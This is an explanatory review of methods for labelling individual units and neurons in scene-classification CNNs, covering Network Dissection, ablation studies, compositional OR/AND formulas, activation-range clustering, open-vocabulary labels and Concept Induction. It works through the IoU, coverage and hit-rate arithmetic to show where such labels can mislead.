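Whether an IoU of 9% is low depends on how much of the images airplanes cover, which the IoU alone doesn't show. If airplanes covered 0.1% of positions, a unit active on 1% of positions could score at most 10%. A score of 9% would then mean that the unit was active on about nine-tenths of the airplane area. About nine-tenths of its active area would still lie on other things, because the threshold marks the top 1% of positions as active however rare airplanes are. If airplanes covered 1% of positions, the maximum would be 100%, and 9% would be a poor result.

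Bau and colleagues therefore tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two airplane categories, "airliner" and "warplane". They counted an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation was above 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplanes it accepted and the share of other images it rejected.

That is strong evidence that the unit responds more to airplanes than to most other objects, but most images that activate it may still show something else. If the rule missed airplanes and accepted other images at equal rates, it would accept 85.6% of airplanes and 14.4% of everything else. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes, so a collection of 100,000 images divided equally among the categories would contain 200 airplanes. The rule would accept about 171 of them and about 14,400 other images, a precision of about 1%.

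The ImageNet test doesn't fully separate an airplane from an airport either, because many photographs of airliners presumably also show runways and terminals. Pictures of empty runways and of airplanes in unusual places would be more informative.

### Switching units off

A label describes what a unit responds to but doesn't show whether the network uses that response. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means setting a unit's output to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit hardly changed a network's overall accuracy but could greatly reduce its accuracy on particular categories. Removing the five units that mattered most to a category cut accuracy on that category by about 28%, and removing ten cut it by more than 40%.

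Bau and colleagues did the same with conv5_3, without retraining the network afterwards. For each scene, they ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one alone harmed recognition of that scene in the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on different images. For a single scene, they measured balanced accuracy at telling it from all the others, where guessing gets 50%.

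The four most important units for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing units does more damage than the balanced accuracies may suggest. If the network hardly ever mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, its original balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognises about 28% after losing four units and 7% after losing twenty.

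The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for each scene reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units instead reduced it by an average of only 3.6 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that, at least in this layer, the network recognises a scene through a fairly small group of units rather than one dedicated unit. The groups must also overlap heavily, because with 20 units for each of 365 scenes and only 512 units in total, the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 scenes. A unit for snow or trees could easily be useful for that many.

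Keeping only 20 units still loses some of the network's information about ski resorts, however. Balanced accuracy gives little weight to confusion between similar scenes. If the damaged network classified every image of one other snowy scene as a ski resort, its false-alarm rate would rise by only 1/364, and its balanced accuracy would fall by about 0.14 percentage points. The 20 units may therefore be enough to pick out snowy places with buildings but not to tell them apart.

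Ranking units one at a time can also miss some that matter. If two units both detect snow, either can partly make up for the loss of the other, so both may rank lower than a less useful unit that has no substitute.

### Why ablation does not settle what a unit means

Removing a unit shows which scenes depend on it, but not which part of the image it responds to. The name "snow" still comes from the unit's overlap with the segmentation model's outlines. The unit might respond to any bright, smooth slope, and removing it would harm the classification of "ski resort" just as much.

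Zeroing a unit also removes all its responses at once. Suppose this lowers the network's accuracy on both "bathroom" and "kitchen". The unit may detect sinks, which help the network recognise both rooms, or it may respond separately to bathtubs and stoves. Ablation could cause the same two drops in accuracy in either case, so we cannot use it to tell whether the unit detects one shared object or unrelated ones.

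In another experiment in the 2020 study, the researchers made changes to a photograph of a ski resort that were too small to see but led the network to classify it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas. This is further evidence that the network's answer depends on these units. Even a well-supported label such as "bed" therefore describes only how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs, because an altered image can activate the unit without containing a bed.

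Bau and colleagues also found that units among the four most important for many scenes tended to match their labels best. Units in the top four for only one scene, or for none, had lower IoUs. One would expect this if the clearest object detectors are for objects that many scenes share, such as trees. But the lack of scene names in the vocabulary may also explain part of the difference. A unit that responded to one kind of place as a whole would matter mainly to that scene, and the program could match it only to objects that cover part of the picture. Some of the units that look hard to interpret could therefore be scene units.

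## Labels that join several scenes with OR

Network Dissection keeps only the best-matching concept for each unit, so a unit that responds to both greenhouses and vineyards gets just one of those names. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended the procedure to join concepts into formulas, such as "greenhouse OR vineyard". Many of the resulting labels list several kinds of place. These places may share an object, a texture or a layout, so such a label does not show that the unit has several meanings.

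### Building a formula

Mu and Andreas labelled the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They kept the threshold and the pixel IoU of the original Network Dissection, but allowed the label to be a formula with three operators:

- "A OR B" covers every pixel that has at least one of the two labels.
- "A AND B" covers only the pixels that have both.
- "A AND NOT B" covers the pixels that have the first label but not the second.

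A scene label applies to the whole photograph, so "dining room AND table" covers the tables in photographs of dining rooms.

The program can't test every formula, because 1,105 concepts and three operators give about 12 billion ways to chain three different concepts. It therefore uses beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then combines each of these with every concept, using each operator, and keeps the ten best of the roughly 33,000 results. It adds a third concept to those ten in the same way, and so on up to a maximum length.

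The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and the gains were small after that. For example, unit 106 responds to most sports fields, but its best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-part formula has an IoU of 0.17 and includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields.

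### Formulas for real units

Mu and Andreas print the formulas for the layer's first 40 units, without selecting the clearest ones. For about 25 of them, the best single label is the name of a place. The last column of this table gives the researchers' own description of each unit.

| Unit | Best single label | IoU | Formula of up to three concepts | IoU | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | indoor greenhouse | 0.098 | indoor greenhouse OR greenhouse OR vegetable garden | 0.130 | plants |
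| 10 | highway | 0.065 | (highway OR cultivated field) AND NOT sky | 0.088 | polysemantic: mountains, highway |
| 12 | dining room | 0.042 | (dining room AND table) OR fire escape | 0.072 | polysemantic: dining rooms, fire escapes, others |
| 14 | boxing ring | 0.038 | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers | 0.061 | fences, horizontal lines |
| 25 | corridor | 0.067 | corridor OR sauna OR elevator | 0.083 | empty corridors |
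| 32 | red | 0.045 | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.058 | red things |

With ten concepts, unit 8's formula reaches an IoU of 0.156 and also includes vineyards, leaves, florist's shops and corn fields. All of these contain a lot of greenery, so "plants" seems like the right description. The vocabulary included "plant", which appears in another unit's formula, but "indoor greenhouse" matched unit 8 better. Perhaps the unit responds to dense greenery and not to a single potted plant in a living room, which would make the list of places a more precise description than "plant".

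The formula for unit 12 replaces "dining room" with the tables in dining rooms. This suggests that the unit's strongest responses fall on the table more than on the rest of the room. The unit may still respond to tables elsewhere. "Table" alone would cover the tables in every kind of room, so its IoU would be lower if the unit responded to only some of them, such as those laid for a meal. The fire escapes are harder to connect with tables. With ten concepts, the formula has an IoU of 0.085 and also includes catacombs, throne rooms and altars.

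The "AND NOT sky" in the formula for unit 10 may be weak evidence about what the unit responds to. Suppose that highway photographs make up 1% of a dataset and that sky fills 40% of each one. A unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, and a fifth of that activity lies in highway photographs, all of it below the skyline. The label "highway" has an IoU of 0.1/(0.5 + 1 − 0.1), or 0.07. Excluding the sky shrinks the labelled area from 1% to 0.6% of the dataset, and the IoU rises to 0.1/(0.5 + 0.6 − 0.1), or 0.10. The IoU would also rise for any other unit that responds to something on the ground in these photographs. Excluding an object from a scene can therefore raise the IoU just by shrinking a label that covers too much, and the unit need not respond any less when there is sky in the picture.

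Sometimes a longer formula omits the scene named by the single label. The best single label for unit 23 is "kitchen", with an IoU of 0.046, but its three-part formula is "youth hostel OR stove OR galley", with an IoU of 0.058. The ten-part formula adds microwaves and work surfaces. The longer formulas suggest that the neuron responds to kitchen equipment, which a reader couldn't tell from the single label.

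Similarly, some units labeled "bathroom" may respond more to bathroom fittings than to bathrooms as a whole. "Bathroom" is the best single label for nine units in the layer. Among the three-part formulas, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" appears for three units and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" for two. The preference for fittings would apply to any of these five units that are also among the nine.

Longer formulas also make the units look more different from one another. Only 42% of the single labels belong to just one unit, compared with 97% of the three-part formulas and all of the ten-part ones. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units are specialised, but it is weak evidence, because with billions of possible formulas, two units that respond to nearly the same thing will rarely get identical labels.

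### Related and unrelated combinations

To find out how many units have unrelated meanings, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units along with their ten-part formulas. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned some meaningful combination and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts. They divided the 88 into three groups:

- For 50 units, the concepts in the formula were related in meaning and looked alike, as with towers or bathroom fittings.
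- For 28 units, the words seemed unrelated but the images had a visible feature in common, as with the vertical rails shared by cradles, buses and fire escapes.
- The other ten units responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

A unit's formula can make it look polysemantic even when its images share a common feature. This was true of 28 of the 128 units, whose formulas joined unrelated words. The 40 polysemantic units probably had unrelated words in their formulas too. If so, someone who read only the formulas would have called 68 units, or 53%, polysemantic.

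The 31% figure is uncertain, with a sampling error of about eight percentage points either way. It also depends on what the inspectors noticed. For example, they called unit 4, whose formula is "courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom", polysemantic because it responds to columns and chandeliers. Another inspector might have decided that it responds to grand interiors and counted it as meaningful. But the inspectors considered only the strongest 0.5% of each unit's activations, so they could have missed unrelated meanings among the weaker ones.

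### Why a list of scenes can mislead

A scene can enter a formula even if the unit responds to only a small part of each photograph of it. Let *I* be the number of active pixels that a formula covers, and let *U* be the number of pixels that are active, covered or both, so that the IoU is *I*/*U*. Adding "OR B" covers *h* more active pixels and *m* more inactive ones. The active pixels were already part of *U*, so the new score is

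(*I* + *h*) / (*U* + *m*).

Adding a scene that brings in *h* active pixels and *m* inactive ones changes a formula's IoU from *I*/*U* to (*I* + *h*)/(*U* + *m*), which is higher whenever *h*/*m* is greater than *I*/*U*. If the IoU is 0.06, about the average for a single concept, a new scene raises it by bringing in more than six active pixels for every 100 inactive ones. A unit that responds to an object filling a sixteenth of each photograph meets this condition. A formula that joins two scenes may therefore describe a unit that responds only to an object found in both, such as a sink in bathrooms and kitchens.

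The vocabulary may have no word for what the scenes share. Mu and Andreas had no textures on their list, so no formula could name the horizontal lines in unit 14's images. "Fence" was on the list, but it appears only in the unit's ten-part formula. The three-part formula names three places. The list also had no words for layouts. Corridors, saunas and elevators are all narrow, enclosed spaces, and Mu and Andreas describe unit 25 as detecting empty corridors.

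A formula can leave out a fitting word even when that word is available. Mu and Andreas describe unit 32 as detecting red things, and "red" is its best single label, but its three-part formula has fire station, bullring and boxing ring instead. The colour label covers every pixel that a program classifies as red, whereas the unit may respond to only some kinds of red surface, which the three places happened to match better. Anyone who saw only the longer formula could easily conclude that the unit had three unrelated meanings.

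Longer formulas also have an unfair advantage. Every formula allowed under a limit of three concepts is also allowed under a limit of ten, so raising the limit can never lower the best IoU. Fourteen of the 40 single labels have an IoU below 0.04, the cut-off in Network Dissection, but only two of the three-part formulas do. A cut-off chosen for single labels is therefore too lenient for formulas. A fairer test would choose the formula on one set of images, measure its IoU on another, and compare that IoU with the IoUs of formulas chosen for meaningless activations.

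Mu and Andreas classified the units by looking at images as well as formulas, and put units like the rail detector in a separate group. They warn that a feature missing from the annotations can't appear in a formula, and that failing to find a formula for a concept doesn't prove that the network lacks it. They also caution against treating a formula as causal proof that a network represents a concept, because a formula only describes how well a unit's activity matches the annotations.

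### Using formulas to cause mistakes

A formula that describes a unit correctly should help predict how the classifier responds to a new image. The last step of ResNet-18 computes each scene's score from the units' activations, with a separate weight for each unit and scene. Mu and Andreas chose units with large weights for a scene and edited photographs to activate or suppress those units.

One unit that contributes strongly to "swimming hole" has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in this network and in several others trained on Places365. Another unit contributes to "clean room" and also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", but the edit didn't have the same effect across the other networks. Pasting a cradle into a street scene could change the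 prediction to "fire escape", as expected from a unit that detects vertical rails.

These are hand-picked demonstrations, so they don't show how often a formula would lead to a successful edit. When the researchers varied the size and position of the pasted images, the igloo worked quite reliably and the cradle less so, and very small images usually failed. A successful edit also doesn't show whether a unit has one meaning or several. The igloo may activate the clean-room unit because the unit has two unrelated meanings, or because both kinds of image contain smooth white surfaces.

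### Labelling weaker activations

Mu and Andreas, like Bau and colleagues before them, labelled only a unit's strongest responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided all of a unit's activations above zero into five ranges and looked for a separate formula for each. They chose the ranges with k-means, which finds a given number of central values and assigns each activation to the nearest one. When the program labels a range, it treats only the activations inside that range as active, so a pixel with a very strong response counts as inactive for the weak ranges. Each formula has at most three concepts.

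The original method took more than an hour to find one formula, so running five searches per unit would have taken too long. La Rosa and colleagues cut the time to under two minutes by first calculating an upper limit for each formula's score from information such as the size and position of the labelled areas. The program skips any formula whose limit is too low for it to be the best, so it scores about 130 formulas per unit instead of about 40,000. It still finds the same formula as the full beam search.

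They applied this to the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using annotations from ADE20K. In a separate test, they blanked out the activations in each range and counted how often the network's prediction changed.

| Range | Mean IoU of the formulas | Units with a default label | Answers changed by blanking the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
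| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

Default labels are formulas that recur for many units, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues also ran their program on untrained networks and found default labels in all five ranges. An untrained unit has learned nothing, so the program probably chooses these labels because they cover so many pixels. This is direct evidence that a list joined by OR can appear when a unit has no meaning. A high IoU doesn't show that a label is meaningful, since the scores are highest in the range where nearly all the labels are defaults.

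The middle ranges are more informative. Their labels tend to be general concepts such as building or sky, while the strongest activations match specific objects. The researchers call this progressive specialisation. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in all its ranges, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation gets stronger. In the blanking test, removing a middle range changed nearly as many of the classifier's answers as removing the strongest one, which suggests that the weaker responses also affect classification.

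In La Rosa and colleagues' examples of progressive specialisation, the strongest activations lie on an object and the weaker ones on its surroundings. If a unit responds most strongly to an airplane, for instance, its weaker activations may fall mostly on the sky around it.

The unit may be using the sky as a clue that an airplane is present, but there are two simpler explanations. First, each position in the map depends on a large area of the photograph, so a position centred on the sky can still pick up part of the airplane. Second, the program enlarges a coarse map to the size of the annotations and fills in values smoothly. If one position has an activation of 10 and its neighbour has 0, the pixels between them get intermediate values, and some will fall into the middle ranges even if no position in the original map did. A label such as "sky" for a middle range may therefore describe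 what usually surrounds the object rather than a second thing the unit detects.

### A scene at one strength and an object at another

A unit can get an object label for its strong activations and a scene label for its weaker ones. In a hypothetical dataset, bedroom photographs make up 2% of all pixels, and beds fill a quarter of each bedroom photograph. A unit that responds strongly to the beds, more weakly to the rest of the room, and not at all to other photographs could get the label "bed" for its strong activations and "bedroom" for its weaker ones.

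| Label | IoU for the strong range | IoU for the weak range |
|---|---|---|
| bed | 0.5/0.5 = 1.00 | 0 |
| bedroom | 0.5/2 = 0.25 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 |
| bedroom AND NOT bed | 0 | 1.5/1.5 = 1.00 |

With single labels, the program assigns this unit "bed" in one range and "bedroom" in the other. Both labels accurately describe where the activity falls, but the unit may well be a bed detector whose response fades with distance. In that case, "bedroom" doesn't name anything it detects. Testing this would require showing the unit a bedroom without a bed.

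Broad activation ranges also favour labels that cover many pixels. When La Rosa and colleagues started with the strongest 0.5% of activations and gradually included weaker ones, colour labels became more common and object labels less common, as had happened with Network Dissection.

They doubt that size alone accounts for this. In their annotations, colours and objects cover similar areas on average, yet the two kinds of label moved in opposite directions. The mix of labels also differed between the strongest and the weakest activations when both ranges had the same size. The second comparison is more convincing, because averages over a whole category hide large differences, such as that between a wall and a lamp. They conclude that units respond to different concepts at different strengths. This seems to describe the labels correctly, but some of the difference between strong and weak activations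 must come from objects' surroundings.

### The 85% figure

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 random units by hand. They found that about 85% were polysemantic and about 15% responded to related concepts at every activation strength. Unit 368 is polysemantic, and the labels for its different activation ranges include windmill, closet and amusement park.

The 85% is not directly comparable with Mu and Andreas's 31%, because a unit now passes only if up to 15 concepts, three in each of five ranges, are all related. If each range had a 31% chance of looking polysemantic, and the ranges were independent, 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of units would fail in at least one range. The ranges are not actually independent, and the test also compares labels across ranges. Still, most of the jump from 31% to 85% could come from testing each unit in five ranges.

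Default labels also complicate the count, because almost every unit has one in its weakest range, and it isn't obvious whether "black OR blue OR grey" should count as related to "street". The researchers call the evaluation subjective and offer the numbers only as an indication. At most, then, the 85% means that a label for a unit's strongest activations usually describes its weaker ones poorly. It doesn't mean that most units respond strongly to several unrelated things.

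### Better searches and different scores

Beam search can miss the best formula because it may discard a concept that scores poorly alone but well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes the first practical search that is certain to find the best formula. For every partial formula, the search calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach, and it discards the partial formula only if some other formula is guaranteed to do better. On the Broden annotations, this took about 96 minutes per unit for formulas of up to three concepts, roughly as long as the original beam search on the same computer.

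The guarantee applies only to formulas that add one new concept at a time. The search excludes a formula like "(bed AND bedroom) OR (sofa AND living room)", both because it has four concepts and because it joins two pairs.

On Broden, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365. The best formulas were only slightly better than the ones it found. For the affected units in ResNet-18, they raised the mean IoU from 0.073 to 0.077. Beam search's misses therefore explain little of the mismatch between formulas and units.

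A formula's meaning can change even when its score barely does. One formula changed from "(table OR sink) AND white" to "(white AND table) OR sink", which extended it from white sinks to sinks of any colour but raised its IoU only from 0.036 to 0.040. These errors arise when labels overlap, as they always do when the vocabulary contains scenes, because a scene label overlaps every object in its photographs.

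In other cases, two formulas have the same IoU. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to imply that a ball pit in a dining room would not activate it. The dataset contains no such picture, so nothing supports this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which excludes dining rooms only for flowers, where the dataset does have examples. Only new images could show which formula predicts the unit correctly.

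La Rosa and Gilpin also say that the best attainable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could have any length. That is somewhat too strong for real annotations, because no formula can separate two pixels with identical labels. For example, if a unit responds only to taps and nobody has outlined the taps in the photographs, a formula of any length will fail to single them out.

Another follow-up changes the score. According to La Rosa and colleagues, R. Harth proposed a version of IoU in 2022 to reduce the number of scene labels. For each image, it subtracts from the overlap

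*r* × (active pixels × labelled pixels) / (all pixels).

The fraction is the overlap expected if the activity were scattered at random over the image, and *r* sets how heavily to penalise it. A scene label covers every pixel, so its expected overlap equals all of the unit's activity. The label therefore keeps only a share 1 − *r* of its overlap, or nothing when *r* is 1. With *r* at 1, the label for an object that fills a tenth of the image and contains all the activity would keep 90%. This score removes many uninformative scene labels, but it would also penalise the correct label for a unit that responded to the whole scene.

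### Open vocabularies

Even a perfect search can only use the words on its list. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user write the list. An open-vocabulary segmentation model then marks the pixels that match each word, even if the word was not in its training data. The rest of the procedure is the same as for the five activation ranges.

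They compared the new labels with labels based on human annotations for all 512 units in the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Both methods used the ADE20K vocabulary. The two sets of labels shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their concepts, from the weakest activation range to the strongest. Agreement is lowest for the strong activations, which most other studies rely on. It is high for the weak ones partly because default labels are common there. Some of the disagreements are trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". In others, the two labels were for different things that often appear in the same images, or the units responded to visual patterns that the vocabulary had no word for.

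The mean IoU for the strongest range was slightly higher with the model's annotations, at 0.079 compared with 0.070. This doesn't show that the model's labels are more accurate, because a segmentation model and a classifier may make similar mistakes, such as confusing the same two objects, which would make their areas overlap more.

The main advantage is that users can add missing words. Unit 1 had the label "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, because its images showed shops and the ADE20K vocabulary used here had no word for them. After the researchers added "shop" and "window shop", the new words appeared in the formula and the IoU rose. With the longer vocabulary that Mu and Andreas used, the best single label for unit 1 of a ResNet-18 was already "shop window". If this is the same unit, the label differs only because the vocabulary does.

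The program leaves out added words that fit badly, but it can still keep words that match by chance. Adding words can raise the best attainable IoU on the same annotations but never lower it, so someone who keeps adding words until the score improves needs to check the final label on different images.

An open vocabulary also changes what a scene word means. The segmentation model gives each pixel one word from a list, so if "shop" and "window" are on the same list, a pixel in a shopfront can't be labeled as both. To keep the broader sense that scene names have in ADE20K, a user would have to put the scene words on a separate list, which the method allows.

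Labels depend on the choice of photographs as much as on the choice of words. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K's photographs and annotations to test a classifier trained to identify bird species. The labels for its units' strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, several times the average for a place classifier. The bird photographs used for training contain no pool tables, so the unit presumably responded to something about the tables' appearance, such as a large patch of one colour. "Pool table" was also the most common single label among Mu and Andreas's units, with 15. Some of those units may detect pool tables, since Places365 includes rooms with them, but the bird classifier shows that a high score isn't enough to establish this.

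## One ten-scene classifier labelled by three methods

Network Dissection and its successors need a map of each neuron's activations, so they can't label neurons in dense layers, which are the most likely to respond to a whole scene. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Kansas State University labelled the dense layer of one small scene classifier with three methods that need only one activation per image. The methods often disagreed. One neuron got the labels "shower stall AND cistern", "restaurants" and "Bathroom". The words and instructions that the researchers gave each method largely determined whether its labels named scenes or objects.

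### A small network with overlapping scenes

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues built a classifier for ten ADE20K scenes: bathroom, bedroom, building facade, conference room, dining room, highway, kitchen, living room, skyscraper and street. They mainly chose scenes with many images, but included some that share objects because they expected this to make the neurons more interesting.

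The researchers took six networks already trained on other pictures and fine-tuned them on 6,187 images. They chose ResNet50V2 because it classified 86.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 53.6% for the next best network. Its dense layer has 64 neurons and comes just before the ten scene scores. The researchers recorded the layer's activations for 1,370 images. Fourteen neurons never activated, which left 50 to label.

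The same group had tried an early version of its method on 29 neurons in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), which gave each neuron a long list of objects instead of one label. Images of the listed objects activated 11 of the neurons more than 90% of the time and 10 others less than 1%. The high scores are weak evidence for the lists, because the study did not test the neurons on other images, and a neuron that activates on everything would score 100%. The later paper prints many of the same figures in an appendix and attributes them to an incompletely trained network that classified poorly. The rest of this section covers the network that replaced it.

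### Choosing a label from annotated objects

The group's own method, Concept Induction, searches for a description that fits one set of examples and not another. It labels a neuron in four steps:

1. It finds the neuron's highest activation on any of the 1,370 images.
2. It takes the images that reach at least 80% of this maximum as positive examples and those that reach at most 20%, including zero, as negative examples. It ignores the images in between.
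3. It links each image to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, by looking up the names of the objects that ADE20K's annotator marked in the image.
4. A program called ECII searches for the class, or pair of classes joined by AND, that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

ECII ranks the candidates by coverage. If *P* is the set of positive examples and *N* the set of negative ones, the coverage of a description *E* is

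coverage(*E*) = (|*Z*₁| + |*Z*₂|) / |*P* ∪ *N*|,

where *Z*₁ contains the positive examples that match *E*, and *Z*₂ contains the negative examples that don't.

Neuron 1 has a maximum activation of 10.90. Its positive examples have activations of at least 8.72 and its negative examples at most 2.18. "Crosswalk" had the highest coverage of any description, at 0.994, although some of the positive images may not contain a crosswalk.

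A coverage of 0.994 is less impressive than it sounds, because coverage is accuracy, which is misleading when nearly all the examples are negative. For example, if a neuron had 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a description that matched no images would have a coverage of 990/1,000, or 0.990. "Sofa" might match all 10 positive examples but also 100 negative ones, for a coverage of (10 + 890)/1,000, or 0.900. "Letter box AND go-cart" might match one positive example and no negative ones, which would give it the highest coverage of the three, 0.991.

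This may explain some of the stranger labels, such as "left foot AND mouth" for neuron 34. Every label that ECII ranked first had a coverage above 0.96, so the researchers could not have used the score to identify bad ones. Neuron 60's label, "paper towels AND jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new images of these objects activated the neuron.

Only some of the 2 million classes were also candidate labels, because an image is connected to the hierarchy only through its annotated objects. A class can match an image only if it is one of those objects or a broader class that includes one. The researchers withheld the scene names, so ECII's input for a bathroom image could include a toilet, a tap and a mirror, but not the label "bathroom".

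### A list of common words and a language model

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared Concept Induction with two other ways of labelling the same neurons. One was *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which needs no annotations. It uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and words into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP-Dissect scores how well each picture matches each word by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It then gives a neuron the word whose scores across all the pictures are most similar to the neuron's activations. The researchers ran it on the 1,370 ADE20K images with a list of the 20,000 most common English words.

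The other was GPT-4, a large language model. The researchers gave it no images, only the object annotations of the same positive examples that Concept Induction used and of one negative image per scene. They asked for the top three "classes of objects or general scenario" that were typical of the positive images and not of the negative ones, and used one of the three answers. GPT-4 therefore inferred the label "Bathroom" from the objects listed in the annotations.

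### Testing labels with photographs from the web

The researchers tested each label on new images by searching Google Images for it and downloading up to 200 of the first results. They used 80% of these target images to measure the hit rate, which is the share that activated the neuron, and kept the rest for a statistical test. They counted a label as confirmed if its hit rate was at least 80%, regardless of how many other images activated the neuron. For neuron 1, 165 of 186 crosswalk images (88.7%) activated the neuron, so the label was confirmed.

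The non-target images for each label were the results of searching for the other neurons' labels. Some of these images do show what the label names. Those for "road", for example, include the results for "crosswalk", "central reservation" and "road AND car". A neuron's non-target rate, the share of these images that activate it, is therefore only a rough guide to its false-alarm rate. The rates also can't be compared directly between methods, because each method's labels produced a different set of non-target images.

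Search results also depend on the wording. ECII's first choice for neuron 62 was "sideboard", which had a hit rate of only 21%. Its third choice, "buffet", had a hit rate of 84% and the same coverage. "Buffet" can mean a sideboard, but a search for the word presumably also finds tables of food. GPT-4 labelled this neuron "Dining Room", with a hit rate of 95%, so the neuron may respond more to the food or the room than to the furniture.

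### The activation level behind the percentages

According to the captions of the results tables, an image counts as activating a neuron only if it brings the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum activation. This cannot be right, given the numbers in the tables. For neuron 1, that threshold is 8.72, and the researchers report that 43 of the 47 crosswalk images kept for the statistical test reached it. The median activation of the 47 images would then have to be at least 8.72, but the reported median is 4.13 and the mean is 4.17.

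The percentages seem to count any activation above zero. In the table for Concept Induction's confirmed labels, the median activation on non-target images is zero for every neuron listed as activating on fewer than 50% of those images and above zero for all the others, as expected under this definition. A later study of the same network, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, lists some of the same percentages under the heading ">0".

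Confirming a label was therefore much easier than the captions imply, and the researchers used different standards to choose labels and to test them. An image that gave neuron 1 an activation of 2 was a negative example when the researchers used ECII to choose the label, but a similar image counted as a hit in the test.

This favours neurons that activate on almost anything. The test confirmed "central reservation" for neuron 43, with a hit rate of 96% and a non-target rate of 85%. It also confirmed ECII's third choice for the same neuron, "mountain", with rates of 99% and 89%. GPT-4's label "Kitchen" for neuron 61 failed with rates of 61% and 12%, although an activation of neuron 61 is much better evidence of a kitchen than an activation of neuron 43 is of a central reservation.

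Some smaller errors in the CLIP-Dissect table seem harmless. It gives the number of "bathroom" images variously as 149, 150, 153 and 171, although every neuron with that label should have been tested on the same photographs. The mistakes are probably in the counts, because the percentages are all consistent with 150 images. For example, neuron 7's hit rate of 93.333% is 140/150, but no whole number of the 153 images listed would give that rate. The table also leaves out neurons 57 and 60. Its caption implies they were never active, but the other two tables show activations for both.

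### Five neurons with three labels each

The table gives the hit rate and then the non-target rate, in per cent, for the labels of five neurons.

| Neuron | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | shower stall AND cistern: 100/53 | restaurants: 24/38 | Bathroom: 99/48 |
| 3 | night table: 90/57 | dresser: 95/66 | Bedroom: 98/63 |
| 38 | letter box AND go-cart: 28/31 | bathroom: 91/33 | Living Room: 95/56 |
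| 50 | night table: 66/63 | bedroom: 100/63 | Living Room: 94/63 |
| 48 | road: 100/74 | bedroom: 9/60 | Urban Street Scene: 99/55 |

The percentages don't measure how strongly a neuron responds, so its mean activations on the images kept for the statistical test are also useful. The papers report these means only for confirmed labels, and each mean is based on a few dozen images at most.

For neuron 8, "restaurants" is clearly wrong, because pictures of restaurants activate the neuron less often than other pictures. The hit rates don't show which of the other two labels is better. A room with a shower stall and a cistern is a bathroom, so both searches return pictures of bathrooms. The mean activation was 5.26 for the fittings and 4.10 for "Bathroom", perhaps because some pictures found by searching for "bathroom" show only a washbasin or a bathtub. This difference slightly favours the fittings,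 but a photograph of a shower stall in a shop would be a better test.

All three labels for neuron 3 passed, and all three relate to bedrooms. The mean activations tell them apart better, at about 2.5 for night tables, 2.6 for dressers and 4.7 for bedrooms, so the neuron probably doesn't mainly detect night tables or dressers. It may respond to the bedroom as a whole or to something else in it, most obviously the bed. ECII's second choice, "pillow", had a hit rate of 98% and a mean activation between those for dressers and bedrooms, but pictures of pillows often show beds as well.

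Neuron 38 may have two separate meanings, since it responds to both bathrooms and living rooms, with similar mean activations of 1.79 and 2.00. ECII's second and third choices, which involve prams and a mailbox, also failed, with hit rates of 32% and 23%. Bathrooms and living rooms might instead share a feature that no annotator outlined, such as the way light falls on an indoor wall. The hit rates count even faint activations, so they can't establish that the neuron responds strongly to both rooms, as a polysemantic neuron must.

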